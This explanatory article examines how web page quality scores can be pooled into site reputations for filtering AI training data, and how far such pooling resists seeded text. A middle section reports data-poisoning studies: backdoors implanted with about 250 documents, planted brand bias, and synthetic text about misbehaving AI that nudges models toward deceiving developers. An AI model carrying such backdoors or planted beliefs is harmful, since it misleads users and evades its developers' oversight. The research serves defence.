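# Combining page quality scores into website reputation when filtering AI training data

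## Page scores, websites and seeded text

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Most of that text comes from the public web, which includes both encyclopaedia entries and lists of advertising keywords. Developers therefore filter it, usually by having an automatic tool give each page a number, called a page score, that is higher for pages they would rather keep. They remove pages that score below a threshold, T.

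A developer can pool the scores of a website's pages into a reputation for the site, then use that reputation to raise or lower each page's score. This could correct a lot of errors, since scores for single pages are noisy. But some people publish text in the hope of influencing future models, and a site's good reputation might help their text pass the filter. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests pooling against such attempts, so the case for or against it rests on measurements of the separate parts, on calculation, and on older fields such as spam filtering.

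### From crawl to corpus

Suppose a retired teacher runs a small gardening site and posts a page about pruning apple trees. Such pages often reach training sets through Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has run since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 of these snapshots, and documented the process in unusual detail in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

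The archive stores the page as raw HTML, including menus and cookie notices, so extraction software has to pull out the article. Common Crawl also offers a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it still contained too much menu text. They ran a different extractor on the raw files, and models trained on the resulting text performed better.

Next, a blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites. A language classifier keeps pages it scores at least 0.65 for English, and further rules remove pages with abnormal length or heavy repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained after this stage.

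The next step is deduplication with MinHash, which compares compact fingerprints of the five-word sequences in each page to find clusters of pages that are at least roughly 75% alike. One page from each cluster is kept at random. Penedo and colleagues first tried this across all snapshots, with poor results. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that survived was worse training material than the 90% that was removed. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A final set of rules, chosen by experiment, reduced the total to 15 trillion. One of these rules drops any page where no more than 12% of lines end in a punctuation mark.

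So far, the rules have checked only whether the text of the pruning page looks like ordinary prose. In their survey of the field, *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe such rules as transparent and say they need little compute but don't measure a page's value for training. The website has mattered only for the address blocklist, which either excludes a site or lets it through. The page score comes next and is much stricter. FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb that passes an educational-quality score, holds 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the tokens scored.

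### Two kinds of page score

The more common kind of page score today comes from a classifier, a small model that learns from examples to tell preferred text from the rest. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model to copy those ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb, and kept pages whose score rounded to 3 or more. The smaller model had an F1 score of 82% at that threshold, if Llama's ratings are taken as correct. F1 combines the share of kept pages that deserved keeping with the share of deserving pages that were kept. Filtering raised a test model's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

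In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier without ratings, using two sets of text. The preferred set contained instructions with model-written answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other was a random sample of web pages that had passed the usual filtering rules. The classifier, a very simple one that looks at words and word pairs, learned to distinguish the two sets, and Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. T is therefore the score that separates the top 10% from the rest, rather than a value set in advance.

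The older kind of score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained simple language models on Wikipedia, one for each of 48 languages, and ran them over Common Crawl. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a four-word sentence whose words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, the fourth root of 256 is 4, and so the perplexity is 4: on average the model was as uncertain as if it faced four equally likely words. Four words of forum slang with probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/100 and 1/1,000 have a perplexity of 100. Low perplexity means a close match to Wikipedia, so a filter that needs higher numbers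 for better pages can flip the sign and use −ln(perplexity), which gives about −1.4 for the first text and −4.6 for the second.

Wenzek and colleagues sorted the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity. Journalism and other well-written text tended to land in the best third. Valid text sometimes landed in the worst third, notably chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, so the researchers chose not to delete anything based on the score. A pruning page full of rootstock names could easily end up in the worst third.

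Li and colleagues compared the two kinds directly by training models with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on differently filtered text. They averaged scores over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Their classifier scored 30.2, perplexity filtering 29.0, and the rules alone 27.5. The gap between the first two is small, and they did little to measure how much such results vary from run to run. They also tried keeping the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how likely other pages are to link to a page, but this scored 26.1, worse than using no extra filter.

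### What the scores measure

Both kinds of score measure resemblance to text that somebody prefers. Neither accounts for whether a page is true or why its author published it.

Even "resemblance" needs some care in the case of classifiers. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, worked out what the score of an ideal classifier amounts to. Write p_ref for how probable a page is among the reference texts and p_web for how probable it is among ordinary web pages. Then

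page score = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

and the ranking of pages depends only on the ratio of the two. Say page A has p_ref = 2 and p_web = 1 in some tiny unit, while page B has 6 and 6. Page B is three times as typical of the reference text, yet it scores 0.5 and page A scores 0.67, because page B is also typical of the web at large. A high score therefore goes to pages that are near the reference text and far from ordinary web text.

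Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly strict selections of web pages. Accuracy on exam questions generally went up, but for most reference sets, the models' ability to predict the reference text improved at first and then got worse. A later version of the analysis, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026), reports that training on the selected pages can beat training on the reference set when that set is large enough to use alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing bad pages. If that is right, the score is not good at removing fluent, well-organised pages that contain a false claim.

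The scores also reflect features that have little to do with quality. With one reference set, Nait Saada and colleagues found that shorter pages scored higher. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of pages (the paper gives both figures) went from failing the threshold of 3 to passing it. Part of that rise may be justified, since a tidier page can be easier to learn from, and an automatic rewrite will not preserve the content perfectly. But they also asked people to grade 100 documents by the same criteria, chosen from those whose scores had changed most after the rewrite, and the human grades were 0.77 points below the language model's. At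 least for such documents, some of the overrating was already present in the ratings used to train the classifier.

### Hosts, registered domains and smoothing

Anyone pooling page scores must first decide what counts as one site. In the address news.example.com/pruning, the host is everything before the slash, news.example.com. The registered domain is example.com, the part someone pays to register. One registered domain can contain many hosts.

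The choice matters most where the name and the author come apart. A blogging service may give each customer a separate host under its own registered domain. Pooling by registered domain then lumps thousands of strangers together, and pooling by host keeps them apart. For a newspaper with separate hosts for sport and weather, it is pooling by host that makes the less natural division. And on a forum, neither unit separates one contributor from another. (Papers on training data often use "domain" for any group of texts, such as a topic or a source, which has nothing to do with web addresses.)

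Smoothing moves each page's score toward the score of its site:

smoothed score = w × page score + (1 − w) × site score

The page weight, w, lies between 0 and 1. The site score summarises the site's pages in one number, which for now is their mean score. Suppose the pruning page scores 2.0, its site averages 3.5 and the threshold T is 3. With w = 0.6, the smoothed score is 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6, and the page still fails. With w = 0.3, it is 0.6 + 2.45 = 3.05, and the page passes because of its site's higher average. The same formula can make a good page fail if its site scores poorly.

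The site has no influence at w = 1, while at w = 0 every page on a site has the same score, so the filter cannot single out one of them. Xu and colleagues point out that, in general, any method with one shared weight per group cannot isolate a single example within a group. This would be a serious limitation if someone planted a page on an otherwise respectable site.

### Seeded text

Seeding means publishing a page, or inserting text into one, to change what future models learn as fact or how they behave. The phrase "LLM grooming" sometimes covers this, but it also covers planting sources for AI assistants to look up while answering. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers that AI search assistants gave about the Latvian election of 2026, and found that the covert Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to hostile-state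 sources. The assistants looked up those sources while answering, so the figure is weak evidence about text that models absorbed in pretraining, where there are no citations to count.

An experiment has challenged the natural assumption that a few hundred planted pages would have no effect among billions. Earlier experiments had expressed the attacker's share as a percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the later experiment.

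In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, in this case producing gibberish, that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. They then had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

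With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, and the percentage made no practical difference. In a second set of experiments, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German, and success again depended mostly on the number of planted documents.

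Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, without filtering them by page score. A perplexity filter should catch text that ends in random tokens. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the language-switching experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The result shows that a small amount of poisoned text can be enough once it is in the training data. It does not show how easily such text gets in, though in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that a small share of text inserted as comments would survive the usual filters.

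### Beliefs and personas

The figure of 250 may not apply to beliefs or to a model's persona, meaning the consistent character and values it displays. When a trigger phrase is rare, nothing else in the corpus teaches the model what should follow it, but a claim about a well-known company competes with everything else on the web about that company.

Graf and colleagues come closest to testing this. They planted text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the pretraining data of models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They held the planted share fixed at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens, so larger models were trained on more of it. The resulting bias was about the same at every model size, most clearly at the higher shares. If only the number of planted documents mattered, the bias might have grown with model size, so this is weak evidence that the proportion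 matters for preferences. Ordinary instruction tuning on data without planted text then removed much of the bias, especially from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

Training text about AI can change how models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and asked them, as AI assistants, to choose between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving their developers. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic stories and articles about badly behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. Removing most text about AI cut it to 31%. The increase is a much weaker result than the reductions. It disappeared on questions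 about scenarios that the synthetic text had not covered, and after post-training the model trained on the bad examples did better than the baseline. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of documents. This also shifted models' later choices in moral dilemmas, but only when the reflections were present from the start of training. Tice and colleagues had found that additions in the last tenth of training produced most of the effect. The two teams used different kinds of text and different post-training, so their disagreement about timing is hard to interpret. Both also used far more text than any backdoor needed. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, some 13,000 times the amount in Souly's 250 documents. Both teams leave open whether a small fixed quantity could shift a model's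 character in the same way.

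## Ways of combining page scores into a site score

Smoothing needs a site score, which so far has been the mean of the site's page scores. A developer could also use the median, the share of pages that score well, or the number of pages that score well. The same site can rate very differently under these rules. The rules also differ in how much a few new pages can change the result, which matters if someone may be adding pages to influence it.

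Few pipelines combine page scores into a site score. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), a paper on selecting training data by its position in the web's network of links, notes that existing methods mostly treat documents as independent units. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) similarly notes that the usual filters use only a page's text and no information about its host. Some of the clearest exceptions are efforts to collect mathematical text and research that rates sites by how well existing models predict their text.

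### Four rules on one small site

Suppose the retired teacher's gardening site has ten pages, with these scores on a scale from 0 to 5:

2.0, 2.8, 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 3.7, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.4

The pruning page scores 2.0, and T is still 3. The mean is the total score divided by the number of pages, 35/10 = 3.5. The median is the middle score when the pages are sorted by score, or the midpoint of the middle two when the number of pages is even, which here gives 3.6. The count of pages at or above the threshold is 8, and their share is 80%.

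Now the site gains two extreme pages. The table gives the results if both score 0, and if both score 5.

| Rule | Ten pages | Two pages scoring 0 added | Two pages scoring 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.50 | 2.92 | 3.75 |
| Median | 3.60 | 3.45 | 3.75 |
| Share above threshold | 80% | 67% | 83% |
| Count above threshold | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Two junk pages are enough to pull the mean below T, which can make other pages fail. With w = 0.3, the pruning page had a smoothed score of 3.05 and passed. Its smoothed score is now 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.92 = 2.64, so it fails, although nobody has edited it. With the median as the site score, its smoothed score would be 0.6 + 0.7 × 3.45 = 3.02, and it would still pass.

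Every new page moves the mean a little, unless its score happens to equal the mean. If a site has n pages with mean m, a new page that scores x moves the mean by

(x − m) / (n + 1)

The first junk page therefore takes 0.32 off the gardening site's mean. On a site with 1,000 pages and the same mean, it would take off only 0.0035. A quality score of 0 to 5 limits how far one page can lower the mean, but −ln(perplexity) has no lower limit. A page of random characters with a perplexity of a million scores −13.8, which could noticeably lower the mean of a small site.

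A minority of unusual pages barely affects the median. With five junk pages, a third of the gardening site is worthless, and the mean has dropped to 2.33 but the median is still 3.2. The median falls below 3 only with the seventh junk page. This is reassuring if the unusual pages are the classifier's mistakes, but if they are seeded pages that the classifier has correctly marked down, the site keeps a good reputation that it arguably no longer deserves.

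Leaving ties aside, the median is above T exactly when more than half of the pages are above T, so a test on the median is a share rule with the cut-off fixed at 50%. Using the share directly lets a developer choose a stricter or looser cut-off. However, the share discards some information, since a page that scores 2.9 counts the same as one that scores 0. It is also crude on very small sites. With two pages, for example, it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

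Adding bad pages to a site never lowers its count. The gardening site could publish ten thousand junk pages and its count would still be 8. A count shows how much good material a site has, which is useful but is a poor measure of reputation. It also favours large sites, since a site with a million pages will probably have ten good ones.

The mean and median are on the same scale as the page scores, so they can go straight into the smoothing formula. A share of 80% or a count of 8 would need converting first. The pipelines that use shares and counts avoid this conversion by turning them into a yes-or-no test for the whole site.

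### Using a site's score to find more pages

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a share rule to look for mathematical pages that a classifier had missed. They first trained a simple word-based classifier to tell 500,000 pages of *OpenWebMath* (2023), a collection of mathematical web pages, from 500,000 random Common Crawl pages. They then ran it over 40 billion pages and kept the top-scoring ones, up to a total of 40 billion tokens.

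Many mathematical pages were still missing, mainly because the classifier's positive examples lacked variety. Shao and colleagues therefore grouped all of Common Crawl by site and treated a site as mathematical if they had collected over 10% of its pages. People then marked the parts of those sites that contained mathematics, such as the questions section of mathoverflow.net, a forum for mathematicians. The uncollected pages in those parts became extra positive examples for a new classifier, and the process started again. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages containing 120 billion tokens. They stopped because the third round had already collected nearly 98% of that material.

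A cut-off of 10% is lenient, since a site can qualify even if the classifier has rejected almost nine in ten of its pages. That makes sense for finding pages the classifier missed when people will check the result, but it would be a poor way to define a trustworthy site.

DeepSeekMath is unusual in that a site's reputation can slightly change the scores of pages everywhere, because pages from a qualifying site help train the next classifier. Smoothing changes only the scores of pages on the same site. In DeepSeekMath, a page planted in a marked section could become a positive example despite its low score, although one example among hundreds of thousands would have little effect.

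It's hard to tell how much the site step contributed. After training on the new collection, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 23.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 11.5% after training on OpenWebMath. But the new collection was about nine times as large and included a lot of Chinese text, either of which could explain much of the difference.

Marking sites by hand is feasible partly because a few sites hold much of the text. In *OpenWebMath*, 100 of the 131,206 sites supplied 46% of the characters. Its developers inspected the largest sites by hand and removed those that were poor or clearly not mathematical. The other 131,000 are too many to inspect this way, so any reputation for them has to come from an automatic rule.

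In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) chose sites by counting their qualifying pages when they built FineMath, another collection of mathematical pages. They had a large language model grade web pages on a 3-point scale, where 1 meant some mathematical content and 3 meant step-by-step solutions at a suitable level, and trained a classifier on the grades. They then listed every site with at least 10 pages scoring 2 or higher, and added sites with at least 10 addresses in OpenWebMath or InfiMM-WebMath, a similar collection.

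The listed sites had 7.7 billion addresses in Common Crawl. Ben Allal and colleagues extracted the text and discarded pages that held only menus and similar content, which left 7.1 billion pages. They scored all of these again with a second classifier, which used a 5-point scale and put more emphasis on reasoning. After they also removed duplicates and text in other languages, 21.4 million pages with a score of at least 3 remained, or about 1 in 330. Being on a listed site was therefore very weak evidence of a page's quality.

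If the gardening site were about mathematics, it would miss the list with its eight good pages out of ten, while a huge forum with ten good pages would be on it. This seems unfair, but wrongly including a site only wastes some computing time, because each page still has to pass the second classifier, while wrongly excluding one loses all its good pages. When the site score is only a first filter before page scoring, it's reasonable to ignore bad pages and look for signs of good ones.

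The wider search did find more material. When Ben Allal and colleagues applied the same final classifier to InfiMM-WebMath alone, pages scoring at least 3 came to 20.5 billion tokens, compared with 34 billion for FineMath. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), which based its pipeline for text about computer code partly on DeepSeekMath, also finished by testing single pages. The pipeline started from 280 billion pages and kept only those that scored 5 out of 5. All of these projects dropped any page that failed the final test, however good its site, whereas smoothing can keep such a page if its site scores well.

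### Perplexity correlations

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, gave site scores a larger role. They observed that, for some text, the existing models that predict it best also do best on a given benchmark (a standard test of ability). They reasoned that such text is probably good training material for that benchmark. Finding it requires no new large model, since anyone can download public models and measure how well they predict a page.

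They took 90 public models and 9,841 websites, each with at least 25 pages in a sample of web text. They used 25 pages from each site, cut into chunks of 512 tokens. For each model they measured the loss on each chunk, which is closely related to perplexity and is lower when the model predicts the text better. They expressed the loss in bits per byte to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Then they applied the mean rule to the losses, averaging over the chunks of each page and then over the pages of each site. This produced a table with a row for each model and a column for each site.

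The next step was to compare, for each site, the order of the models by loss with their order on the benchmark. Let y be a model's error rate on the benchmark and r the rank of its loss on the site, with 1 for the lowest loss. The site's correlation score is

γ = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) × (r_k − r_l)

where the sum runs over pairs of models k and l, and the sign is +1 if model k makes more errors than model l and −1 if it makes fewer. Take three models, A, B and C, with error rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. If their losses on a site rank 1, 2 and 3, the pairs contribute 1 (B and A), 2 (C and A) and 1 (C and B), for a total of 4. If the losses rank 2, 1 and 3, the total is −1 + 1 + 2 = 2. If they rank 3, 2 and 1, it is −4. (The paper's formula counts each pair twice, which doubles every total and leaves the order of sites unchanged.) Thrush and colleagues used ranks because a few extreme losses had made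 estimates from the raw values unreliable, much as a few extreme pages can distort a mean.

They then took sites in descending order of γ, using all of each site's text once, until they had enough tokens. This method selects whole sites and doesn't separate good pages from bad ones within them.

As an optional last step, Thrush and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish text on the selected sites from text on other sites, and used it to score every page. A page from a rejected site could then be included if its wording resembled that of the selected sites. This worked slightly better than keeping every page from the selected sites, which they suggest may be because it chooses individual pages rather than whole sites.

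Few people would pick the sites at the top of the list by hand. The top ten for ARC Easy, the easier part of the school science questions, included the sites of two children's hospitals, an animal hospital and several eye clinics. Any explanation of why health information helps with science questions would be speculative, and the score itself does not measure quality or truth.

Thrush and colleagues first trained models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens and ranked seven selection methods on eight benchmarks, half of them in languages other than English. Their method, with the page classifier, had an average rank of 1.75, where 1 is best. Random selection averaged 3.75, as did the classifier by Li and colleagues with its usual English-only filter. That classifier improved to 1.38 with a language filter suited to each benchmark.

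They published their plan for larger tests in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and evaluated them with a combined score from 22 benchmarks. Their method beat the classifier by Li and colleagues on raw web data, and the benefit grew with model size. The method gave no benefit on data that had already been extensively filtered.

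A plausible explanation is that nearly all the sites in the filtered data had about the same correlation score, so choosing the best ones achieved little. On a scale where a perfect match would be 1, sites in the raw data ranged from −0.07 to 0.32. Sites in the filtered data ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, and the vast majority were above 0.29. The same limit applies to any site score, including a plain mean of page scores, so the value of pooling depends partly on how much filtering comes before it.

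### Scoring pages without their sites

In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a method called PreSelect that calculates a similar score for each page separately, without grouping pages by site. They used six models from Meta's Llama family, which make 15 pairs. A page's score is the fraction of pairs in which the model with the lower loss on that page also has the higher average benchmark score. If this is true of 12 pairs, the page scores 12/15 = 0.8.

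They calculated this for 900,000 pages, 300 from each of the 3,000 most common sites in their data. They then trained a simple classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring pages and 200,000 of the lowest, and used it to select the top 10% of a much larger pool. Sampling by site helped vary the pages but had no effect on any page's score.

Shum and colleagues trained models of 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen in different ways, and averaged their results over seven tasks. Random selection scored 28.1. Selecting whole sites by perplexity correlation scored 28.6, and the version with a page classifier trained on site labels scored 29.3. PreSelect scored 33.4. Its lead was smaller on a broader set of 15 tasks, where it scored 40.3, compared with 37.1 for whole-site selection and 37.2 for random selection.

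They blame the poor results on judging whole sites. About 1,500 sites were enough to supply all the training text, so all other sites were dropped, including Wikipedia. The Guardian's share of the text rose from 0.12% to 1.12%. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, fell from 40.0 to 36.3. The page classifier avoided some of these problems but learned from misleading examples, because each page was labeled good or bad according to whether its site had been selected. The words it most strongly associated with good text included "Archives", "Navigation" and "Gamercard".

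This is a believable account of what can go wrong when pages inherit a label from their site, but judging sites may not have caused the whole gap, because PreSelect also changed the models that do the scoring. Thrush and colleagues used about 90 models from many families, whereas PreSelect used six from one. Shum and colleagues say that in early trials with models from different families, the benchmark results were so noisy that their own method couldn't beat random selection. They suggest that this noise is probably why perplexity correlations had failed on filtered data.

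Some evidence supports that explanation. In their later experiments, Thrush and colleagues also calculated correlations page by page with their mixed set of 90 models, and they report that the method in general gave no benefit on filtered data. So page-level scores worked on well-filtered text with six related models but apparently not with the 90 mixed ones. A fair test of pooling would use the same six models to compare losses averaged by site with losses kept separate for each page.

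Shum and colleagues also accept the main argument for grouping, which is that the loss on a single document, particularly a short one, is sensitive to odd or garbled text, and averaging over a group makes it steadier. They preferred a rank-based score partly because it tolerates such noise without grouping. For a developer whose page scores are already fairly reliable, their results are a reason to pool lightly, if at all. The results are less informative for a developer with very noisy scores, and neither team tested seeded pages.

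### What to treat as one site

Thrush et al. and Shum et al. both grouped pages by host, as the lists of their selected sites show. The top sites in Thrush et al., for instance, include several separate blogs hosted by Blogspot. But grouping by host can split a single site. Shum et al. list sacred-texts.com and www.sacred-texts.com separately, though both are addresses for the same library of religious texts, and they also list Wikipedia's English pages separately from their mobile versions. A method that counts pages or requires a minimum number of them could treat such a site as two smaller ones.

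A host can also be too large a unit. Shao and colleagues marked sections of sites for this reason, and *OpenCoder* (2024), a report on building language models for code, lists similar sections of Chinese sites. It has separate entries for the questions and the documentation on cloud.tencent.com, for example. Sections may differ in author, subject and sometimes language. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* found that scores from classifiers trained on English vary with the mix of languages on a host. The mean score of a bilingual site could therefore make its English pages look worse than they are.

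Suppose a host has 40 guides that average 4.1 and 200 forum posts that average 1.9, for an overall mean of 2.27. With w = 0.6, a guide that scores 2.8 would get 1.68 + 0.91 = 2.59 and fail if the unit is the host, but would get 1.68 + 1.64 = 3.32 and pass if the unit is the section. In this example, the choice of unit changes the score more than the choice between most of the rules. But smaller units have fewer pages, and three pages are too few to establish much of a reputation for a section.

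Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, faced the same problem at Google and let the size of the unit vary. They wanted to estimate how accurate web sources are, using 2.8 billion simple facts, such as Barack Obama's nationality, that software had extracted from over 2 billion pages. The extraction software made many errors, so a false fact might be the software's fault and not the page's. They therefore scored a source with a weighted mean:

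accuracy = Σ (c × v) / Σ c

where, for each fact, v is the estimated probability that it is true and c is the probability that the source really states it. Suppose a page seems to state three facts, with v of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and c of 1, 1 and 0.2. A plain mean of v is 0.6. The weighted mean is 1.72/2.2 = 0.78, because the third fact is probably an extraction error and counts for little. A developer could weight page scores in the same way, giving less influence to pages on which the classifier is unreliable.

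Most pages supplied too few facts to judge, and 74% of the web addresses in the data gave fewer than five. Dong and colleagues arranged sources in levels, from a whole website, to one type of fact on that website, to one type of fact on a single page. They started at the finest level and merged any source with fewer than five facts into the level above. They split any source with more than 10,000 facts at random into smaller ones of similar size.

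One of their examples uses tighter limits, with a minimum of 5 facts per source and a maximum of 500. A website has 1,000 pages, each with one fact of a different type. Each page has too few facts, so it merges into its type of fact. Each type still has only one fact, so it merges into the website. The website now has 1,000 facts, which is too many, so it splits at random into two sources of 500. The split is meant to save computing time. Because both halves have roughly the same mixture of facts, it doesn't make the score for any part of the site more precise, and it wouldn't help to isolate a seeded page.

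Merging and splitting improved the results when the system started with no information about which sources were reliable. The average squared error of its estimates of whether facts were true fell from 0.105 to 0.090, and the share of facts it could assess rose from 85% to 94%. But when Dong and colleagues started from facts confirmed by Freebase, a public database, merging and splitting increased the error from 0.054 to 0.059. They argue that this starting information helps most with small sources, which have little data of their own, and that merging those sources loses some of the benefit. The exact limits mattered less. A minimum above 5 made little difference, though a minimum of 2 made the estimated probabilities less accurate.

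These sources are measured by facts rather than page scores, but the method also works with page scores. A filter could use a section's score if the section has enough pages, otherwise the host's score, and the registered domain's score if the host also has too few pages. Testing would be needed to set the minimum page counts. Thrush and colleagues required 25 pages per site, which would leave the ten-page gardening site without a score.

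The last resort needs an exception for blogging services. Dong and colleagues merged only sources with the same parent, assuming that these have something in common, but that assumption fails for unrelated blogs on one service. A new blog set up there to publish seeded text would receive the average reputation of all the others. For such services it seems better to stop merging at the host and use the individual page scores for very small sites.

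## How alike the pages of one site are

Smoothing only makes sense if a site's other pages help predict the quality of the page being scored. If good and bad pages were scattered across the web at random, a site's average would be useless for judging its next page. Developers can measure how alike a site's pages are, but the measurement helps less in choosing the page weight than one might expect.

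### Variation between and within sites

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It starts from the variance of all page scores, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean. This variance has two parts. The part between sites reflects how far the sites' long-run averages lie from each other, and the part within sites reflects how far pages lie from the average of their own site. Then

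ICC = between / (between + within)

An ICC of 1 means that all pages on a site have the same score, and an ICC of 0 means that knowing a page's site doesn't help predict its score. The ICC is also the correlation between the scores of two pages picked at random from the same site. If it is 0.5 and one page scores a point above the web's average, the best guess for another page on that site is half a point above that average.

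When each site's average comes from only a few pages, the averages differ partly by chance, which can make sites look more distinct than they are. If the variance within sites is 0.5 and each site contributes five pages, chance alone gives the site averages a variance of 0.5/5 = 0.1. The standard method of estimating the ICC corrects for this.

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Malte Ostendorff of the Common Crawl Foundation estimated the ICC for ten classifiers. He took 224 random files from a crawl in early 2024, about 0.25% of the total, and kept only the hosts with at least three pages in those files. This left 3.01 million pages on 532,628 hosts. Six of the classifiers score quality, including the one by Li and colleagues and a faster imitation of FineWeb-Edu's. The other four score how much a page is about science, education, technology or medicine. The ICC was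 between 0.43 and 0.62, so differences between hosts account for about half the variation in scores.

That is a substantial amount, but knowing a site's average reduces the error in judging one page by less than half. If the variance within sites is half the total, the standard deviation within sites is √0.5 = 0.71 of the total. Someone who knew only a site's exact average would still be off by 71% as much as someone who guessed the web's average every time.

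Some of the likeness also comes from language. Ostendorff included pages in all languages, although most of the classifiers learned from English text. The classifier by Li and colleagues gave the median non-English host a score of 0.29 and the median English host 0.0005. In a smaller set of 27,950 hosts that he reports in more detail, split about evenly between the two groups, the mean scores were 0.37 for non-English hosts and 0.04 for English ones. That gap accounts for roughly 0.027 of the total variance of 0.060 between hosts. So nearly half of what looks like reputation under this classifier may only be the difference between English and other languages, which a developer who has already filtered by language can't use. Language can't explain all of the likeness, because the FineWeb-Edu imitation gave the two language groups almost the same mean score and its ICC on the smaller set was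 still 0.55.

Subject matter probably contributes too. On the smaller set, the score for medical content had an ICC of 0.53, close to FineWeb-Edu's. Pages on one site tend to share a subject and a house style, and any classifier that responds to these will give the pages similar scores, whether or not they are good. Different classifiers can also give high scores to different sites, so a site's reputation depends on the classifier used. Across 462,494 pages, scores from Li and colleagues' classifier and a quality classifier by Nvidia had a rank correlation of −0.46, so pages that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other.

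The ICC might be lower in a real pipeline, because Ostendorff describes no deduplication or rule-based filtering before scoring, and near-copies of a page on the same host would raise the ICC. However, the ICC hardly changed when he required five or ten pages per host instead of three.

### How many pages a reputation needs

A site's average becomes more trustworthy as it includes more pages. With m pages, the variance of site averages is between + within/m, and only the first term is real. The real share is called the reliability:

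reliability = between / (between + within/m) = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The version on the right is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists devised to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when it is made longer. With five pages and an ICC of 0.5, it gives a reliability of 2.5/3 = 0.83. The table shows the reliability for an ICC of 0.5 and for the lowest and highest ICCs that Ostendorff found in the main sample.

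| Pages scored | ICC 0.43 | ICC 0.50 | ICC 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few pages. The 25-page minimum that Thrush and colleagues used looks cautious by this measure, although they averaged losses rather than quality scores.

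Ostendorff also tested directly how well a few pages from a host predict the rest. For each host, he compared the share of sampled pages that scored above 0.5 with the share among the remaining pages. The rank correlation was 0.53 for samples of three pages and 0.57 for samples of five, and it levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages. The plateau figure must come from a separate set of scores for a full crawl from 2017, because the comparison in his own sample stopped at nine pages.

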